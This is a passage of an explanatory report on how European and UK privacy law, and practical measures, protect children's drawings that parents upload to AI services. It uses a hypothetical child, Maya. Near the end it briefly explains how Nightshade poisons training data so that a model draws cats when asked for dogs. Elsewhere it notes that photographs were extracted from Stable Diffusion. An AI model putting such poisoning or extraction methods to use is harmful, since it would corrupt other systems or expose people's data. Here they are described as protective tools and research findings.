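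ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, because erasing a stored picture doesn't undo the training. Objecting before training is much more useful, since the company can still leave the drawing out.

If a company breaks the GDPR, the family can complain to a regulator or go to court. They can claim compensation, even for distress, but they have to prove that the violation caused harm.

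### How regulators and courts have treated AI training

In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to. Two months later, the DPC took X to the Irish High Court over the use of European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts and later made that commitment permanent.

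The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common position. In Opinion 28/2024, published that December, the EDPB accepted that companies could sometimes rely on legitimate interests to develop AI models if they passed the usual three-part test. It said regulators should consider where the data came from and whether people knew it was online. Extra safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out before training, could help a company pass the test.

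The EDPB also considered whether a finished model itself contains personal data. A company can treat its model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Researchers extracted photographs from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so its developers would struggle to show that this version meets the test.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to delete the data concerned. The EDPB added that they may sometimes order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model itself. Such an order would resemble the American model deletion orders, but the regulator would have to show that it was proportionate.

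Meta resumed its plans in 2025. It made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and added measures to de-identify and filter the data. In May the DPC acknowledged these changes and required Meta to report on how well they worked.

That month, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court refused. After a preliminary assessment, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive. It gave weight to Meta's safeguards, to the fact that the posts were already public, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. It ruled this way even though it recognised that the training would include data about minors and other people who had not written the posts.

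The ruling came in an urgent proceeding and doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe. It also concerned public posts, so it gives a company less support for training on a drawing that Maya's father uploaded in a private chat.

In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, including images of children. The earlier Meta case was about what the company could use for training.

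### Children who appear in adults' posts

Meta excludes posts from under-18s' accounts but can use a child's picture that an adult has posted publicly. Supporters of this approach can argue that the parent chose to make the picture public and could have limited the audience. They can also argue that identifying every picture connected with a child would require Meta to analyse people's posts more closely. Drawings would be especially hard to exclude, because software can't always tell a child's drawing from an adult's rough sketch.

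The objection is that the child didn't choose to have her drawing posted or used for training. She may not know it was posted, and if her parents don't object for her, the right to object is of little use until she is older. By then the company may have trained several models on the drawing. A mother who posted a drawing for her friends in 2015 also wasn't deciding whether Meta could train an image generator on it.

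The argument for exclusion is stronger for photographs, because they can show a child's face and software can more easily recognise that a child is in the picture. For drawings, companies could focus on removing personal and school names, which would address the main privacy risk without requiring them to guess each artist's age.

### The proposed Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposed text, reproduced by the analytics company SealMetrics, kept the special mention of children. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the proposal would also give people an unconditional right to object.

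Supporters want more certainty for companies. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Digital Regulation* that relying on legitimate interests for AI is often difficult in practice. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the current uncertainty has held back European AI development.

National governments initially opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (April 2026), although the EU's data protection authorities had supported it provided it included safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, deleted the article from its May draft.

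The proposal returned in September as Article 88bis. ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), warning that technology companies could use students' and teachers' data to train AI. The Council nevertheless included the article in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Article 88bis would confirm legitimate interests as a possible ground for AI training, but companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Sensitive information could remain in training data only if companies had collected it incidentally. They would have to delete any they found or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The rules on sensitive information could matter for a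 drawing of Maya's grandmother in hospital.

The Council also wants to clarify when pseudonymised data is personal. As in EDPS v SRB, a recipient that can't identify anyone could treat the data as non-personal. KIberblick explains that this wouldn't apply to contractors processing data on a company's behalf. A contractor reviewing chats for Google would still have to follow the GDPR.

The privacy group noyb strongly opposes the plan. Its *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) argues that AI companies' profits would generally override people's rights and that using data for AI would automatically be lawful. That seems to overstate the change if the balancing test remains. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object in the new article already exists. The Council's version would also be weaker than the Commission's unconditional right to object, so Maya's father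 might still have to give reasons.

noyb wrote that Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported objections included the lack of an impact assessment.

None of these changes is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the responsible commissioner hoped this would happen in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expected the talks to continue beyond February. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided.

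In September 2026, the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would restrict children's access to social media. According to Duball, it aims to protect minors' safety, privacy and well-being online. Restricting children's own accounts would not by itself stop a parent from posting a child's drawing.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The definition of personal data and the balancing test are largely the same, so Maya's father's upload would receive similar protection in London. Where a service relies on a child's consent, children in the UK can give it themselves from age 13.

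The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the Children's Code to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The code has 15 standards. Services should put children's best interests first, collect as little data as they can and use high-privacy settings by default. If a 14-year-old uploaded her sketchbook to an AI service that trains on uploads by default, the company would need a compelling reason for that setting. The ICO and courts take the code into account when they apply the law, but the code doesn't create a separate offence.

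The Children's Code from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) mainly protects children who use a service, so it does less for a child whose father uploads her drawing to an adults-only tool. If many children use the tool despite its age limit, the company may have to follow the code. In February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit about £14.5 million, partly because it had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13 and had not checked users' ages effectively.

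The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote some of the code's approach into law. Companies designing services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support those children. They must also recognise that children may understand the risks less well than adults and have different needs at different ages. Like the code, this duty focuses on children as users.

The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that don't require the balancing test. The list includes responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people, but not AI training, so a company that wants to train on Maya's drawing still has to weigh its interests against hers. The Act confirms that scientific research can be commercial, which might help some AI developers use data for research, but not every training project counts as scientific research.

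### How the GDPR compares with COPPA

| | COPPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Children under 13, mainly when they use an online service themselves | Any identifiable living person, with particular care for children |
| Does it cover a parent's upload to a general AI assistant? | No | Yes, if the upload relates to an identifiable child |
| Does the company need parental consent? | Generally yes, before collecting a child's personal information | Only in some cases, such as when it relies on consent from a young child |
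| Can the company train on the drawing? | Yes, with the required notice and consent | Yes, with a valid legal ground; consent is not always necessary |
| Does it cover an AI assistant's guess about the child? | Not if the guess is based on an adult's upload | Probably, if the child is identifiable |
| Who can take legal action? | The FTC and state attorneys general | Regulators and the people affected |

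The GDPR protects more children, but COPPA can give parents more control before a company collects anything. If Maya uploaded her drawing to a children's app in Boston, the app would generally need her father's permission first. A similar app in Dublin might be able to rely on legitimate interests instead, in which case it would be up to her father to object.

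## Ways to reduce the risk and what each leaves uncovered

Maya's father can choose what he sends to an AI company, even though he can't change its legal obligations. If he covers her name on the paper before photographing it, the name stays hidden when her grandmother saves the photo and uploads it to another service. The privacy settings on his account don't apply there.

### Keeping the picture on the device

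The most complete protection is a model that runs on the family's own phone or computer, because the company never receives the picture. FTC staff don't regard an app that works this way as collecting the photo. Phones can now describe a drawing without a server, but the main phone makers' tools for redrawing one mostly depend on servers.

Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) describes AI Edge Gallery, an app for Android phones and iPhones that runs a small open model on the phone. Its Ask Image feature can identify objects or text in a photo without contacting Google's servers, according to Android Authority. Maya's father could show it the portrait and ask for a bedtime story, but the story would have no illustrations. The app's add-on "skills" include one that looks things up on Wikipedia, so not everything works offline. He can switch the phone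 to flight mode to check that a feature doesn't need a server, although an app could still send something once it's back online.

Image generation has been moving away from the phone. Pixel Studio, an app on Google's own phones, used both cloud models and on-device processing, according to Google's *Remix Photos with Nano Banana in Gemini*. In June 2026, Google removed the app's ability to create images and began directing users to Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Pixel Studio's latest update marks the end of the Pixel-exclusive app*.

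Samsung's Drawing Assist, which turns a sketch or photo into a new image, needs a network connection and a Samsung account. Samsung (2026) says it sends the drawing to a server only to provide the feature and doesn't store it. Galaxy phones have a switch that limits Samsung's AI features to on-device processing, but SamMobile (2025) reported that turning it on disables Drawing Assist. Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* (2026) still lists image editing among the cloud features. A parent could use the switch to stop a child from sending drawings through Samsung's tools, but not through other apps.

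Some of Apple's models interpret images on the device, but the one that generates and edits images runs on servers Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers don't store users' data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. Apple built its latest models with Google, but its software chief, Craig Federighi, said it uses none of the models Google offers its own customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). If the system works as Apple describes, no stored copy of the portrait remains for a reviewer to see or a developer to train on. Outside checks are better evidence than a privacy policy alone, though a parent still has to rely on the experts.

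Families can also animate a drawing at home with the Animated Drawings code and trained models, which Meta released in 2023. Closing the online demo wouldn't disable copies that people have already downloaded. But the software is ageing. An October 2024 record on Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to August 2024, and Meta's instructions call for Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024. The program probably still runs, but a parent who has never used a command line would struggle to install it. Users will often have to correct the figure's outline by hand, because the software's own outline was good enough in only 42.4% of the pictures that Smith and colleagues tested.

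A phone that backs up photos automatically will still send the portrait to a server, whichever app animates it.

### Cleaning up the portrait before an upload

If Maya's father wants an illustrated storybook from an online assistant, he has to upload the portrait from the phone. The table starts with the on-device option, then applies the other measures one after another.

| Measure | What it removes | What the company still receives |
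|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the device | The whole upload | Nothing, unless the phone backs up the photo |
| Cover the writing and crop to the edge of the paper | Maya's name, school and class; the letter and framed photo on the table | The drawn family, the file's coordinates, the prompt and the account data |
| Strip the file metadata | The date, time and coordinates | The drawn family, the prompt, the account data and an internet address |
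| Leave her name and age out of the prompt | The plainest statement of who drew it | The drawn family, a request for a children's story, the account data and an internet address |
| Use a temporary chat | Nothing from the upload | The same information, usually for a shorter time and without training |

The father can cover the writing with a strip of paper before he takes the photo. This is safer than blacking out the words afterwards, because the name never enters the file. In 2023 researchers showed that the editing tool on Google's Pixel phones could leave cropped-out parts of a screenshot recoverable from the saved file. Google fixed the fault, but the fix didn't repair pictures people had already shared.

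Cropping also removes clues to the family's location. Shi and colleagues developed a more elaborate defence for outdoor photos, which replaces small distinctive details with ones that suggest a different place. One version reduced the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash could locate to within a kilometre from 25.7% to 3.8%. But that version used Gemini itself, so a family would have to upload the original photo to protect it. Cropping is easier for a photo of a drawing on a kitchen table.

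Removing a photo's metadata doesn't hide the phone's internet address, which usually gives a rough location. Studies of location privacy in photos often don't address this problem. *GeoCloak*, for example, excludes internet addresses and account data from the threats it tries to prevent.

The father can ask for a story about a girl and her grandmother, then say "Maya" when he reads it aloud. He can ask for short sentences instead of giving her age. Software meant to remove personal details from what he types may miss some. *RedactionBench* (2026) gave OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model built for this purpose, a score of 0.58 on a measure inspired by two standard ones that run from 0 to 1. If he has mentioned Maya in earlier chats, the company may still be able to connect the new story with her.

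In Europe, the GDPR requires particular care with children's data. If a parent leaves out a child's age when uploading a drawing, the company may not know a child made it and is then less likely to take that care. But the parent can't see how the company weighs the child's interests, so giving it less information is probably still better.

A teacher with 25 drawings can number them on the back and keep the list of names on paper. Her email address may still reveal the school, so covering the pupils' names matters most.

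None of these measures changes what Maya's drawing shows, so if her father doesn't want the company to know about the grandmother in the hospital bed, he has to crop her out or choose another drawing.

### Automatic checks by companies

Companies could scan every upload for personal details, which would help families who take no precautions. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested software for this task on 500 pages of business documents. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a tool that let it crop and zoom, still missed at least one name, contact detail or identifying number on 96.8% of the pages that contained any.

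The test was harsh because the software had to draw a box that closely matched the correct one and label it with the right type of information. A name hidden under a box marked "address" counted as a miss. The pages also averaged almost nine of these details each. If a tool catches 90% of details and its misses are independent, it would find every detail on only 39% of pages with nine, but it would find both details on 81% of drawings that show just a name and a school.

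Training a detector to find private areas in images helps considerably. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a detector trained on similar pictures marked 78% of the private areas in 2,989 photos, while a method without such training marked 26%. The study did not test children's drawings, in which letters may be backwards or partly covered by crayon. Human checkers might catch more, but this would let strangers read the children's names.

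Companies could also try to detect children's drawings and exclude them from training. No published study appears to have measured how well software can distinguish these drawings from other uploads. The attempt could itself reduce privacy. To build the detector, a company would need many children's drawings, preferably with the artists' ages, and it would have to analyse adults' pictures too. If it saved the results, it would have a new record of which account holders probably have young children.

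That argument is a good one against a system that estimates and stores ages, but it has less force against a simple check of the prompt. In Google's own sample prompt, the user says that a child made the drawing, so a company could exclude chats with similar wording from training without examining the picture or keeping a new record about the family. The check would miss drawings from parents who don't mention a child. If it wrongly excluded an adult's doodle, the company would lose one training example, so it could accept many false alarms, provided it didn't respond to them by demanding proof of age.

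### Opt-ins, shorter storage and smaller datasets

If companies asked for a separate opt-in for training, parents who never opened the settings would no longer give permission by default. A company might lose around half of its potential training pictures, judging by Meta's demo, where about half of the uploaded images came with permission. The company would still be asking the account holder rather than the child, but it could at least suggest that parents ask the child first.

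If a company deletes children's drawings sooner, staff, hackers or a court can reach fewer of them later, but deletion doesn't change a model that the company has already trained on them.

Smaller datasets involve fewer families. In Meta's experiments, models trained on a few thousand checked drawings performed almost as well as those trained on the full collection, and training took under five hours instead of 20. However, the company has to pay people to check the pictures. A small dataset also makes it easier for an image generator to memorise individual pictures, though this matters less for software that only marks a figure's joints.

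### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a trained model. During training, the software caps the size of each picture's contribution to the changes in the model, adds the contributions together and mixes in enough random noise to obscure any single one. A number called epsilon (ε) describes the strength of the protection:

probability of a result with the drawing ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it

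The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped, and practical versions allow a tiny chance of exceeding it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trained on Maya's drawing. If ε is 1, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most about 23%. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks usually stay well below the limit.

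Researchers often choose higher values of ε, which require less noise, because noise makes models less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time with ε at 8, compared with about 80% without the noise. Later methods have improved on this, but image generators are harder to train this way. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which describes recovering photographs from Stable Diffusion, also reports that attempts to train a small diffusion model with differential privacy repeatedly failed, even with very weak protection.

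The basic guarantee of differential privacy covers one example, but a child may have many drawings in the collection. If three copies of Maya's portrait went into training with ε at 1, the stranger's estimate could rise to 69%. A company can avoid this by treating everything from one account as a single example. That would cover all of her father's uploads together, but a copy from her grandmother's account would count separately, so Maya's protection would still depend on how many accounts uploaded her drawings. Differential privacy also doesn't address stored copies or human review.

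### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, make small changes to a picture that are meant to interfere with AI training. Glaze is intended for artists whose style other people imitate by fine-tuning a model on their work. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures should pick up a different style. Nightshade is meant to discourage companies from training on pictures without permission. If enough altered pictures of dogs enter the training data, for example, the model may start drawing cats when users ask for dogs.

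Neither Glaze nor Nightshade hides what a picture shows, so Maya's name and school would remain readable. Nightshade depends on many altered pictures, so one family portrait would have almost no effect on a large model. Glaze addresses imitation of an artist's style, which is a serious problem for a working illustrator but a small one for most seven-year-olds.

Recent research suggests that neither Glaze nor Nightshade is dependable even for its intended purpose. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024) found that people could still imitate styles protected by Glaze and similar tools with little effort. *LightShed* (Foerster et al., 2025) identified pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, so a company could recognise them before training. Glaze's developers acknowledge that it isn't a permanent solution. They can release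 stronger versions, but these won't protect copies that people have already downloaded. A school that wants to display drawings online would do more for the children by covering their names and putting the page behind a password.
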